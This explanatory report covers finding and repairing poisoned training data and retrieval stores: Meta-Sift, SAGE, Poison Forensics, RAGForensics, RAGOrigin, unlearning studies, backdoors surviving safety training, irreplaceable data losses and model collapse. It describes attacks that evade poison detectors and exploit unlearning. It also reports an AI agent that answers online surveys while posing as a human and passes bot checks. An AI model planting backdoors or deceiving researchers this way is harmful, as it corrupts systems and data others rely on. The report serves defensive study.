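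Existing automatic methods did not reliably choose clean data. In one test, a method that chose the images closest to a reconstructed class average selected only poisoned images for the class under attack, whereas random selection would have given a subset that was 90 per cent clean.

Zeng and colleagues' own method, Meta-Sift, relies on the tendency of a model trained on clean data to do badly on poisoned data. It looks for the split of the dataset where a model trained on one part does worst on the other. Testing every split would take far too long, so Meta-Sift gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during training. It repeats this with different random numbers, combines the results, and selects the examples with the highest weights in each class. Under a wide range of attacks, the selected subset was entirely clean.

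The method assumes that most of the data is clean and that poison differs from it in a way a model can detect. It would be of little use on the Phantom Transfer datasets, where every answer was poisoned.

Later methods also accept a smaller subset in return for greater purity. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), for example, starts with a few examples that pass very strict tests and gradually adds more, again assuming that poison is a minority within each class. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) looks for a small subset that still contains enough information to train on. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses its clean subset to run repair tools that normally need a trusted sample of about 5 per cent of the training data.

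Some defences need a purer subset than others. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series* (2024), fewer than five poisoned samples in the subset noticeably raised the attack's success rate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that weakens more gradually. When 5 per cent of its trusted set was poisoned, one version's chance of ranking a poisoned input above a clean one fell from 98.4 to 93.1 per cent. The version that did best with a clean set fell further, from 99.7 to 87.8 per cent. Contaminating 1 per cent of the set with poison from a different attack made almost no difference. But an operator who takes the trusted set from the suspect data is likely to include the same poison the detector is meant to find.

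Confirmed poison can be useful if the operator labels it as poison. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, compare each suspect image with a small set of images that experts have confirmed as clean or poisoned:

poison score = sum of (weight × g) ÷ sum of weights, where weight = exp(τ × similarity)

For each confirmed image, g is 1 if it is poisoned and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ determines how much more weight the closest matches get. If τ is 10 and a suspect image has a similarity of 0.9 to a poisoned image and 0.6 and 0.5 to two clean ones, its score is about 0.94. The part of the system that measures similarity learns from a separate dataset, so the poison can't affect it.

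On CIFAR-10, against attacks without a trigger, this method found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every setting and discarded less than 2 per cent of the training data. Even a handful of confirmed poisoned images helped substantially. Spreading the clean examples evenly across the classes mattered more than having many of them. The method can't start an investigation because it needs a few confirmed poisoned examples first. But an operator who finds even three or four invoice messages from the attack should store them next to the clean copy, clearly marked, and use them to find the rest.

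## Tracing and repairing the damage

Comparing snapshots can show when an error began, but only if the operator has snapshots from before it began. To trace an error, the operator starts from a single wrong output and looks for the records that caused it, whenever they arrived. This can work without a clean copy of the data, though a clean copy makes the results much easier to check.

### Estimating the effect of each record

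The most direct way to trace an error would be to remove one record, retrain, see whether the error goes away, and repeat for every record. In the invoice example, 110 of the 200 spam messages contain "invoice", which gives the word a weight of 5.5. Removing one of the attacker's messages leaves 109 of 199 and lowers the weight only to 5.48, so the filter still blocks nearly all the same bills. The test also doesn't distinguish the attacker's 100 messages from the ten ordinary spam messages that contain "invoice", because removing any one of the 110 has the same effect.

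Nobody can retrain a large model once per record. An influence function estimates the result from the trained model alone:

change in loss on the error ≈ (g_error · H⁻¹ g_record) ÷ n

The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the wrong answer, so the loss rises when the wrong answer becomes less likely. The gradient g_error lists how much this loss changes when each parameter moves slightly, and g_record lists the same for the loss on one training record. H is a table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change, and n is the number of records. A large positive result means that removing the record would make the model less likely to make the error.

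H has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with a billion parameters, that makes 10¹⁸ entries, or about four million terabytes at four bytes each. Programs can approximate the calculation without storing all of H, but it is still slow. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) tried it on a model trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, and it had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors. On CIFAR-10 it finished, but its precision (the share of flagged images that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images it flagged) were both below 69 per cent.

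Shan and colleagues attribute this to poison working as a group, with each record contributing little. Adding up the individual effects doesn't solve the problem. Removing one invoice message lowers the word's weight by about 0.023, which suggests that removing all 100 would lower it to 3.2, but it actually falls to 1. *Delta-Influence* (2024) nevertheless builds on influence functions to help a model unlearn poison.

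### Ruling out groups of records

The method that Shan and colleagues propose tests groups instead. A model needs the poison to make the error, so removing only harmless data should leave the error as strong as before. The search has six steps:

1. Take the exact input that the model got wrong, the wrong label, the model and all its training data.
2. For each training record, calculate the direction in which the parameters of the last layer would move if the model had learned nothing from that record.
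3. Use k-means to divide the records into two groups with similar directions.
4. For each group, make a copy of the model and train it to give every class the same probability on those records, while keeping its answers on all the others.
5. Put the original input to the copy. If the wrong label is at least as probable as before, discard the group as harmless.
6. Divide the remaining records again, and stop when no further group can be ruled out. The records left over are the suspected poison.

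In one test on CIFAR-10 with a yellow square as the trigger, the model's average loss on the wrong label was 0.09, equivalent to a probability of about 91 per cent. The loss was 0.02 (98 per cent) after unlearning a harmless group and 6.91 (0.1 per cent) after unlearning a group containing the poison. A gap this wide makes the decision in step 5 easy.

The team tested six attacks on image and malware classifiers, in nine combinations of attack and dataset. Precision was at least 98.4 per cent and recall at least 96.8 per cent. In the test with the yellow square, the team poisoned a tenth of the training data. At the rates measured there, a search through 50,000 images would find about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned ones and wrongly flag about 25 others. Searches took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor.

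The missed records may not matter much. The team reran an attack that used eyeglasses as the trigger, leaving out the poisoned photos its method had missed. The attack's success rate fell by only 0.08 per cent, compared with 1.02 per cent when the team left out the same number of poisoned photos at random.

The search can also help distinguish poisoning from other causes. An ordinary mistake depends a little on much of the training data, so forgetting either half should disturb it. If the first round rules out neither group, the operator treats the error as unrelated to poison. This rule correctly identified all 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors tested as unrelated to poison.

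The method requires the complete training set, the model's parameters and the exact input, so an operator who kept only a description of the error can't use it. It also assumes that the attacker controls at most half the data and can't interfere with the training program. The experiments covered only classifiers, which choose one label from a short list, so the accuracy figures don't apply to language models that write long answers.

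Attackers who know the method can add harmless records that lie between the clean and the poisoned ones. With 10,000 of these, precision in one test fell from 99.8 to 94.1 per cent, a larger drop than the 4 per cent worst case in the paper's overview, but the attack's success rate also fell, from 99.8 to 21 per cent. An attacker might also design an error so that the search points to an innocent supplier. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm any accusation, using reliable provenance records.

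In federated learning, several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, so no investigator can search all the records. Jia's *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* describes a method that instead traces one misclassified input back to the participants responsible.

### Tracing retrieved documents

When a chatbot that looks up documents gives a wrong answer, an investigator can start with the few documents it retrieved for that answer. Deleting those may not be enough, because other planted documents can rank just below them. In *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) address this with RAGForensics, a tool that repeats the search. It retrieves the five closest documents and asks a language model whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer. It sets aside those that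 do and searches again, until it has found five that don't.

Suppose an attacker has planted eight documents. The first search might return five of them, and the second might return the other three along with two genuine ones. The third search would then return five genuine documents, and the tool would stop without reading the millions of others.

In tests with three attacks and three document collections, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2 per cent of the planted texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7 per cent of the genuine ones. Asking the chatbot to explain which documents it had used was less reliable, missing between 17 and 33 per cent of the planted texts in the PoisonedRAG attacks described earlier.

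The judging model has instructions to ignore whether the reported answer is true. This lets it work on subjects its training didn't cover, but it would flag genuine documents if a user reported a correct answer as wrong. An attacker could try to use this to get genuine documents deleted. Someone therefore has to check the answer before starting the search, and read the flagged documents before deleting them.

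After the deletion, the operator repeats the question. If the wrong answer stays the same, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no attack on the document store caused it. The model may have learned the error in training, from poisoned data or from ordinary mistakes. If the answer changes, the deleted documents were probably the cause, but they may contain honest mistakes. RAGForensics can't trace attacks that produce random wrong answers, because the reported answer gives too little information about what to look for.

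Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), a team with several of the same members, report in *Who Taught the Lie?* that this tool fails when an attacker disguises the connection between a planted text and the false answer. Their newer tool, RAGOrigin, first sets how far down the ranking to search. It gives the language model the documents in groups of five, starting with the closest to the question, and stops when half the groups tested do not produce the wrong answer. If the first two groups produce it and the next two don't, the search covers 20 documents.

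RAGOrigin then gives each document three scores: how closely it matches the question according to the retriever, how well a language model can predict the question from it, and how likely it makes the wrong answer. It puts the scores on a common scale, averages them and divides the documents into two clusters. It flags the cluster with the higher average as suspected poison. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to keep all three scores low while still getting the document retrieved and the wrong answer produced. But RAGOrigin always flags a cluster, even if no document is poisoned, so the operator first needs other evidence that documents caused the error.

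The team tested RAGOrigin against 15 attacks, three of them designed to evade it, and on a collection of 16.7 million texts. The team reports high accuracy throughout, including when several attackers had planted texts independently.

### Comparing the repairs

Once the operator knows which records caused the error, the choice of repair depends on whether they affected the model's parameters.

| Repair | Best suited to | Time and cost | How it can fail |
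|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting documents from a retrieval store | False documents that the model only looks up | Minutes | Copies remain, or the next update brings the document back |
| Returning to an earlier model | A fault with a known, recent start | Minutes or hours, plus the loss of later improvements | The earlier model already has the fault |
| Retraining on clean data | Any fault that came from the training data | The full cost of training | Some poison remains in the data |
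| Further training on clean data | General decline, or a fault whose behaviour the operator knows | A fraction of the cost of training | The clean data doesn't correct the fault |
| Unlearning | Known poison in a model that costs too much to retrain | A fraction of the cost of training | Traces remain, or the model gets worse |

Deleting a document is simple only if the operator finds every copy. Retrieval software often cuts documents into passages, stores an embedding for each and keeps recent answers for reuse, so the operator has to delete the affected passages, embeddings and answers too. The operator should also add the document's hash and source to a blocklist, or the next crawl may restore it, though blocking the hash won't stop a reworded version.

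Returning to an earlier model is useful while a slower repair is under way. If the mail filter goes back to last month's version, bills get through again at once, but so does some spam that began this month.

Retraining works well when the operator has found all the poison, but it can fail when some remains. In the experiments in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had manipulated 1 per cent of the training data, and the effects persisted after retraining even when the defender had removed 80 per cent of the manipulated records. In a training set of 50,000 records, that would leave 100 manipulated ones. Schoepf and Foster (2024) likewise stress in *Potion* that the remaining poison puts the trigger back into the new model.

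Removing too much data is therefore often better than removing too little. If all the poisoned messages the operator has found came from a few accounts in one week, deleting everything from those accounts does the mail filter little harm. If the error persists after retraining, the investigator can still trace it in the new model.

### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to produce the model that retraining without certain data would give, using much less computing. Many were designed to comply with privacy law, which may require a company to delete a person's data. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on poisoned data in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned records and up to a tenth of the computing used for the original training. These conditions were generous, since an operator rarely knows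 of every poisoned record.

One set of tests used an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, with poison intended to lower its overall accuracy. The table compares the poisoned model with a retrained model and with the result of the simplest method, which continues training the poisoned model on the clean records.

| Poisoned images | Accuracy of the poisoned model | After further clean training | After retraining |
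|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 81.67% | 87.71% | 89.24% |
| 1,000 | 77.20% | 87.57% | 89.24% |
| 1,250 | 69.62% | 86.69% | 89.24% |

Further training on clean data recovered 80 to 87 per cent of the lost accuracy. Some of the more elaborate methods made the classifier worse, and two of them, including one that reverses the training steps for the poisoned records, left it no more accurate than random guessing.

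Targeted poison was harder to remove. The team poisoned 1.5 per cent of the data so that the classifier mislabelled chosen images, and did the same to GPT-2 so that a word such as "Disney" changed how it classified a film review. No method fully removed the effect from both models. Reversing the training steps helped with the classifier but not with GPT-2. The paper's title somewhat overstates its results, because several methods reduced the damage from particular attacks, though none worked for all of them.

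Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons. Poison moves the parameters further than the same amount of ordinary data does, so a short repair can't move them all the way back. The poison also moves them in directions that clean data hardly affects. The evidence for both comes from simple linear and logistic models, so it is only suggestive for larger ones.

The same study shows how a weak test can make a failed repair look successful. A common test measures the model's loss on the deleted records, since an unusually low loss suggests that they still influence the model. Most of the methods did well on this test, but none fully passed a stricter one. Before training, the team had added a faint random pattern to some records and kept a copy of each pattern. Training on these records leaves a slight match between the patterns and the model's gradients. If a method had completely removed the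 records' influence, the gradients would match the old patterns no better than new ones.

One of the eight methods, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), weakens the parameters that matter much more to the poisoned records than to the rest. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, SSD removed a simple backdoor when the defender had identified only a tenth of the poisoned records. This probably worked because all those records contain the same link between trigger and label, so a few of them are enough to identify the parameters that encode it. The poison in the failures above was subtler and had no single visible trigger in the images, so this result is consistent with them.

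SSD can damage the rest of the model. Schoepf and Foster's version, less sensitive to unusual records, reduced the average accuracy loss from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. In a later comparison, *MUBox* (2025), the defender again had the full list of poisoned records. One method preserved accuracy when 2,500 CIFAR-10 images had wrong labels but not when 5,000 did. A method that drives many parameters to zero best balanced removing the effect of the wrong labels with preserving accuracy. The benefit of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack, however, and none of these studies shows a method that reliably matches retraining.

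Attackers can also exploit unlearning. According to *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024), an attacker can plant records designed to make later deletion inaccurate. Some methods track their estimated error and retrain the model when that error passes a limit. The attacker can force the company to retrain repeatedly by asking it to delete the planted records.

### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

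Safety training is further training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. Whether it removes a backdoor seems to depend on whether the training examples correct the planted behaviour. Examples that did so worked well when Souly and colleagues tested them in 2025. Hu and colleagues gave their agents more general safety training in 2026, and the backdoor remained.

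Results from before 2025 are now mainly of historical interest because they come from older models. One example is the GPT-2 tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, in which further training on clean data didn't remove the effect of the trigger word. However, the version of GPT-2 they used has only 355 million parameters and never had the safety training that a current chatbot receives.

Tracing the poisoned records gives the operator a better chance of removing a backdoor. The records may show both the trigger and the planted behaviour, which would let the operator write training examples that pair the trigger with the right response. These examples are unlikely to help against a second backdoor whose records nobody has found.

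A company that rents a model over the internet has fewer options. According to Li and colleagues, defences applied after training typically need access to the model's parameters. Without that access, the company can block inputs that contain the trigger, report the fault to the supplier or switch to another model.

### Models and datasets made from the corrupted one

A corrupted model can pass its fault to other systems if developers fine-tuned it for other tasks, trained a smaller model on its answers, or used it to label or filter a dataset. The operator has to use the provenance records to find the models and datasets derived from it or made with its help.

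A poisoned mail filter can also corrupt its own training data. Suppose it moves 40 genuine bills to the junk folder, and the next retraining treats everything left there as spam. After the operator removes the attacker's 100 messages, 50 of the 140 messages still labelled spam contain "invoice", compared with 10 of the 100 labelled legitimate. The word's weight is still about 3.6. If the weights of other words stay the same, the filter will still block a bill whose other words favour legitimacy by 3 to 1. The operator therefore also has to correct the labels that the poisoned filter produced.

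Reading the data does not reliably reveal such effects. In the Phantom Transfer experiments, models picked up a preference from answers that showed almost no sign of it. If a corrupted model wrote part of a fine-tuning set, the safest course is to discard that part and regenerate it with an uncorrupted model, even if every answer looks harmless.

A team should repair the data first, then the original model, then everything built on it. If it repairs a fine-tuned model but not the model it came from, the next update can bring the fault back. Outside customers need the dates and hashes of the affected versions so that they can check their own copies.

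### Acceptance tests

The operator should run every acceptance test on the corrupted system before running it on the repaired one. If the corrupted system passes a test, then passing it after the repair is no evidence that the repair worked.

The operator next tries to reproduce the original error, using the exact input, settings and documents saved during the investigation. If the system's answers vary, this test needs many attempts. If the error doesn't occur in 300 attempts, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that its rate is now below 1 per cent. That may be enough for a mail filter, but an agent that can delete files needs a far lower error rate, which takes many more attempts to confirm.

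A repair can remove the recorded error but leave similar ones, so the test should include variants of the input that caused it. For the mail filter, these might include "bill" and "payment", longer and shorter notes, and mail from other suppliers. For a backdoor, they include the trigger in other positions, in other languages and in the middle of a long document. The exact trigger has to stay in the test too, because it can keep working after similar phrases have stopped, as it did in the Pythia model. The people making the repair shouldn't see all the variants beforehand, or they may fix only those.

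The operator also has to check that the repair hasn't damaged ordinary performance. In tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues, one unlearning method lowered the accuracy of language models by 10 per cent. Detecting a smaller loss takes a large test. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 95 to 94 per cent, the operator needs about 8,000 test messages for each version, or fewer if both versions sort the same messages. The operator again needs to count the results for invoices separately.

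How much confidence a pass gives depends on how often the tests would detect an incomplete repair. Suppose the operator puts the chance that the repair is complete at 70 per cent, and a complete repair always passes. If the tests detect 90 per cent of incomplete repairs, the chance after a pass is

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10) ≈ 0.96

If the tests detect leftover poison only 30 per cent of the time, the probability is 0.77, little better than before. For a small model, the operator can measure this rate by retraining several times with some of the known poison left in and counting how often the model fails the tests. This is usually too expensive for a large model, so the operator has to guess the rate.

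After the system returns to use, the operator should keep questions that test for the error and its variants in the fixed set it runs every day, because the next crawl can bring back a deleted document and an old backup can restore a poisoned record.

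## When the data cannot be replaced

Retraining, unlearning and restoring a snapshot all need good data that still exists somewhere. Corruption becomes permanent loss only when nobody can measure the event again, nobody holds an independent copy, and nobody can work out the true values from what remains. Nobody can remeasure the temperature at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport on the evening of 6 April 2026, for example, but the readings from neighbouring stations give a fair estimate. The mail filter's data is even easier to replace, because new mail arrives every day and senders keep copies of their bills.

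Data can become irreplaceable in several ways. Someone may destroy or overwrite the record. The record may survive but contain too many false entries to be reliable. Or the source may stop producing clean data, so the old records remain intact but nobody can add to them.

### Two accidents with only copies

Two well-documented cases of destroyed records were accidents, but they show what an attack on the only copy of a record would do.

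On 26 September 2025, a worker was moving lithium-ion batteries at a data centre in Daejeon when one sparked, starting a fire that burned out a server room. The centre ran 709 South Korean government systems. All of them stopped, and full recovery took 95 days, according to *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the reform plan of the country's national AI strategy committee (국가인공지능전략위원회).

The fire also destroyed the files on G-Drive, an internal cloud store in that room. Civil servants had kept their working files on it since 2018, and they were required to save documents there instead of on their own computers. Jeong (2025), in *NIRS fire destroys government's cloud storage system, no backups available*, explains that the centre copied most systems daily to a remote site, but that G-Drive's storage was too large and slow for this. Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of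 Government Officials' Work Data Lost* puts the loss at about 858 terabytes and the number of actual users at 125,000, but Jeong gives 750,000 civil servants, and Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* gives about 191,000 in 74 agencies.

Some of the files could be recovered, although an Interior Ministry official had called them completely lost. Reports that had gone through formal approval also existed in a separate document system. The Ministry of Personnel Management, which had kept everything on G-Drive and suffered most, searched its staff's computers, emails and paper records. In April 2026 it rewarded two officials who had spent four months writing recovery software. According to *‘국정자원 화재 유실자료’ 되살린 공무원들*, a report in the Korean newspaper 세계일보, the software recovered five million of the ministry's work records. The report doesn't explain where the software found them.

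A backup would not always have helped. According to 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, a state audit from September 2026 found that 237 of the centre's 690 backup facilities were in the same room as the originals, and that some systems lost both. The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026) reports that the auditors estimated the damage at 351.1 billion won, including social costs. The centre had estimated about a sixth of that.

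Kyoto University lost files in December 2021 although the hardware was undamaged. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which supplied the university's supercomputer, had updated a script meant to delete old log files, and the script deleted users' files instead. It deleted about 34 million files, or 77 terabytes, from 14 research groups, according to the university's notice, reproduced in StorageNewsletter's *Kyoto University Lost 77TB of Research Data Due to “Accident” During Backup* (2022). Four of the groups could not restore their files from backup. RCR Wireless News' *HPE software problem spikes 77 TB of Kyoto University research* reports that about 28 terabytes had no backup and that about 8 terabytes of actual research data was permanently lost. HPE accepted full responsibility, according to The Stack.

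The deletions went on for 43 hours and did not affect files changed since 3 December. This probably made the fault harder to notice, because the files people were working on were still there. An attacker who wanted to destroy an archive quietly would also delete the files that nobody had changed recently.

The number of terabytes lost is a poor measure of the harm, because some data can be recreated and some can't. A research group can rerun a simulation if it still has the program and the inputs, but it can't observe last year's earthquake again. Kyoto permanently lost eight terabytes, which would fit on a single hard drive, so a second copy would have cost very little.

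Unlike these accidents, an attack could also fill the backups with false records, because a false entry may go unnoticed for months, whereas a fire is obvious at once. Suppose an operator keeps 30 daily backups and overwrites the oldest every night. If an attacker changes some records and nobody notices for a month, every backup contains the false records and the true ones no longer exist. A second system that copies the first in real time would receive the false records within seconds.

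According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*, South Korea's government plans to run its 76 most important systems with a backup system at a separate data centre. It also plans to replicate 121 of Daejeon's systems in real time by mid-2027. These measures protect against another fire but not against false entries, for which agencies also need dated copies. The strategy committee's plan does require agencies to back up their data separately, even if they have a recovery system.

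### A river gauge with 50 false readings

Altering records can do more damage than deleting them, because deletions leave a visible gap. Suppose a gauge on a mountain river has recorded the level once a day for 1,000 days, and an access log shows that an intruder changed 50 of the readings, but not which ones. If the intruder had deleted those 50, the operator would still have 950 good readings. Instead, all 1,000 are doubtful, and there are about 10⁸⁵ possible sets of 50 altered readings. The river can rise and fall within a day, so the readings on either side of a doubtful one are little help in checking it.

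How much the operator can recover depends on what other information there is:

| Other information | False readings found | True values recovered | Average level | Highest flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second gauge upstream | Nearly all the large changes | Usually to within 0.2 m | Mean to within about 1 cm | Usually to within 0.2 m, if the two gauges still agree at high water |
| Limits of 0 and 6 m | Only impossible values | None | Mean to within 0.3 m | Between the 51st-highest reading and 6 m |
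| Neither | None | None | Median only, within a range | At least the 51st-highest reading; no upper limit |

With a second gauge, the operator can work out from an earlier, clean period how the two levels are related. Suppose the result is

level here ≈ 0.2 m + 1.1 × level upstream

and genuine readings differ from this formula with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. If the upstream gauge shows 1.0 metres, the formula gives 1.3. A reading of 2.3 metres that day is ten standard deviations too high and almost certainly false.

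Suppose the operator flags every reading more than 0.3 metres from the formula. This wrongly flags about 3 of the 950 genuine readings. It catches all 50 false readings if the intruder changed each by a metre, 49 if by half a metre, 25 if by 0.3 metres and 8 if by 0.2 metres. The operator can replace each flagged reading with the formula's value. The 42 changes of 0.2 metres that go unflagged would move the mean by less than a centimetre, even if they were all in the same direction.

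These results depend on the intruder being unable to change both gauges' records to match. A cloudburst between the two gauges would make a genuine reading look false. The formula may fail at very high water, because the clean period may not have included a large flood.

With only the limits, the operator knows that the level can't fall below 0 metres and has never passed 6, the height of the village street. If the intruder typed in random numbers between 0 and 10, about 20 of the 50 are impossible. The operator can reject them, but knows only that the true values lay between 0 and 6. The other 30 remain hidden, and an intruder who stayed within the limits would leave no impossible values. The limits do restrict the damage to the mean. If each of the 50 readings is wrong by at most 6 metres, the mean is wrong by at most 50 × 6 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3 metres.

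With neither, the operator can't identify any of the false readings but can still put bounds on the true median. Changing 50 readings can move the median by at most 50 places in the sorted list, so the true median lies between the 450th and the 551st reading, counting from the lowest. If these are 1.4 and 1.6 metres, the operator knows the median to within 20 centimetres.

The highest flood is much harder to recover. At least one of the 51 highest readings must be genuine, so the river rose at least as high as the 51st. But the intruder may have replaced a reading of 5 metres with one of 1 metre, and nothing in the record would show it. The damaged record can therefore be good enough for estimating the usual water supply but useless for deciding how high to build a bridge.

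### Surveys that machines can answer

Opinion survey data also cannot be replaced, because nobody can go back and measure what people thought in a particular week. Many researchers use online panels, groups of people whom a company pays to fill in questionnaires. Older data from these panels may be sound even as new data becomes harder to trust.

*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that answers surveys as if it were a person. Westwood tested it on the checks that researchers use to remove bad respondents, including instructions to tick a certain box, logic puzzles and "reverse shibboleth" questions. These last are easy for a machine but too hard for most people, so a right answer suggests that the respondent is a machine. The agent passed 99.8 per cent of the time, according to the paper's abstract as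 quoted in Kiwiblog's *AI and online panels* (2025).

At that rate the checks can make the data slightly worse. Suppose 5 per cent of the respondents are AI agents, and 5 per cent of the real people fail a check because they weren't paying attention. Removing everyone who fails leaves nearly all the agents but only 95 per cent of the people, so the agents' share rises from 5 to about 5.2 per cent.

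A researcher who knows the share of false answers still can't subtract their effect without knowing what those answers were:

observed result = (1 − c) × true result + c × result among the false answers

Here c is the share of false answers. If 52 per cent of respondents support a proposal and c is 5 per cent, true support could be anywhere from 49.5 per cent, if every false answer was in favour, to 54.7 per cent, if none was. The researcher can't tell whether a majority supports the proposal. A larger sample would reduce the sampling error but would not narrow this range.

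Westwood showed that such an agent could get through, but this doesn't establish how many agents are already answering surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that his paper and two later ones "overstate their case" and confuse different risks. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply in May 2026. One of these critics works for Prolific, a panel company, and another used to advise it.

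Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study whose answer to that question was "not yet". Two of its authors work for Prolific, which benefits from that answer. But Natalia Pinzón, a geographer who has studied survey fraud and wasn't involved in the work, called it "rigorous". She considers coordinated fraud by people part of a broader problem. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes similar findings by Litman, a researcher who uncovered a worldwide trade in survey accounts. Many apparent bots were people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted the payment.

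On this evidence, panels still produce usable data, but using them carelessly has become riskier. Researchers can still interview people in person or check their identities, at a higher cost. Those who don't may later find that they can't trust the answers from a given month, when it is too late to ask again.

### Word counts and text from before chatbots

The wordfreq dataset recorded how often people used words in more than 40 languages, based on sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, Twitter and Reddit. 404 Media reports that its creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it because AI-generated spam had spoiled the web as a source.

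The difficulty is easy to see in a formula. Suppose a share s of the collected text comes from AI, and AI uses a certain word k times as often as people do. Then

measured frequency = human frequency × (1 + s × (k − 1))

If s is 20 per cent and k is 10, the word appears 2.8 times as often as people use it. The total would be the same if s were 10 per cent and k were 19, or if there were no AI text and people had started using the word 2.8 times as often. A researcher who sees only the total can't tell these cases apart. Removing the AI text first would solve the problem, but that would require a detector that rarely confuses AI writing with human writing.

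Speer also had other reasons for ending wordfreq. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer writes that collecting large amounts of text used to be reasonable, but people now suspect anyone who does it of building an AI system. Speer did not want to work on anything that could be confused with generative AI or help it. Someone with other views might have continued with a smaller set of trusted sources, so the end of wordfreq doesn't prove that counting words has become impossible.

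The existing wordfreq tables are still useful as a record of earlier language, as are other collections of human writing from before chatbots came into wide use in late 2022. They are valuable because somebody saved them at the time. The date printed on a web page is weak evidence of when it was written, because anyone can put an old date on a new page. An archive's dated copy is better evidence, especially if its hash was public before 2022.

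Old text can still be corrupted in other ways. The nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", for example, came from articles of the 1950s. Text from before 2022 also contains nothing about later events, so it can supplement new data but not replace it.

### The dispute over model collapse

AI-generated text may also harm the models that train on it. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a language model got worse when each new version learned from text the previous one had written. They call this model collapse.

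When each model is trained on the previous model's output, rare subjects disappear first. Suppose 2 articles in 1,000 mention a rare disease, and a model that reproduces this rate perfectly writes 1,000 new articles to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 14 per cent. If none does, the successor can't learn about the disease or pass it on. The chance that the disease has disappeared rises to about 54 per cent after five rounds and about 71 per cent after ten. These losses happen by chance, without any model making a mistake. Real models also make mistakes, which their successors learn.

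The disease can disappear only because each round throws away the earlier articles. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a tenth of the original data in every round, the decline was slight. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who were replying to an earlier version of this work, kept everything and added each round's output to it. For a simple statistical model, they proved how the error grows when every round adds the same amount of data:

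- If new data replaces the old, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first.
- If the data accumulates, the error is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the error after the first, which never exceeds about 1.64.

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large in one case and less than twice as large in the other. The same contrast appeared in small models trained on text, images and molecules.

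In *Strong Model Collapse*, published in 2025, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues studied a simplified model trained on a fixed share of synthetic data. They found that even a small share could stop the model from improving as its training set grew. This is compatible with the earlier proof, because an error can stay below a limit and still never fall. Also in 2025, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the research literature, some of which conflict. They argue that several of the most alarming scenarios depend on unrealistic conditions, such as discarding all the earlier data.

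The reassuring results depend on the original data surviving. A developer who saved its older datasets can add synthetic text to them, but one who downloads the web afresh each time may lose many old pages and get new ones of uncertain origin instead, which replaces some of the data without the developer choosing to. None of these studies measures how much data has been replaced this way, and a filter that selects good synthetic text could change the result in either direction. Whichever side is right, an operator who keeps the originals and records which text came from a model is better off.

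### Ranking datasets by how replaceable they are

An organisation can't protect everything equally well, and the usual rankings mostly measure how much trouble an outage would cause, so they don't put irreplaceable data first. After the Daejeon fire, South Korea drafted a rule that sorts government systems into four grades. According to 세계일보's *‘제2 국정자원 사태’ 막는다… 모든 정보시스템 정기 백업 의무화*, the effect on people's lives counts for 70 per cent of the grade, and the number of users, the knock-on effects and the availability of a substitute count for 10 per cent each.

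Suppose an agency scores two systems out of 10 on each point. A website for booking appointments gets 7 for its effect on people's lives, 8 for users, 6 for knock-on effects and 2 for being hard to replace, for an overall score of 6.5. An archive of river levels gets 2, 1, 1 and 10, for an overall score of 2.6. The booking site ranks far higher, even though the agency could rebuild it and could never measure the old river levels again.

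The draft rule reduces this problem by requiring remote backups for every system, whatever its grade. A system in the lowest grade is allowed up to three weeks to be restored, which is reasonable for an archive as long as a good copy exists. Systems need separate rankings for how quickly they must be restored and how certain the operator must be of keeping their data.

To rank data by replaceability, the operator can go back to the conditions for permanent loss:

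| Data | Can somebody collect it again? | Is there likely to be another copy? | Can somebody work it out from other data? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mail for a spam filter | Similar mail, yes | Yes, with senders and recipients | Not needed | Low |
| Results of a simulation | Yes, with the program and inputs | Perhaps | Yes, by running it again | Low for the results, high for the inputs |
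| River levels with a second gauge | No | Perhaps | Approximately | Medium |
| River levels with no second gauge | No | Perhaps | No | High |
| Survey answers from a given month | No | Perhaps, with the panel company | No | High |
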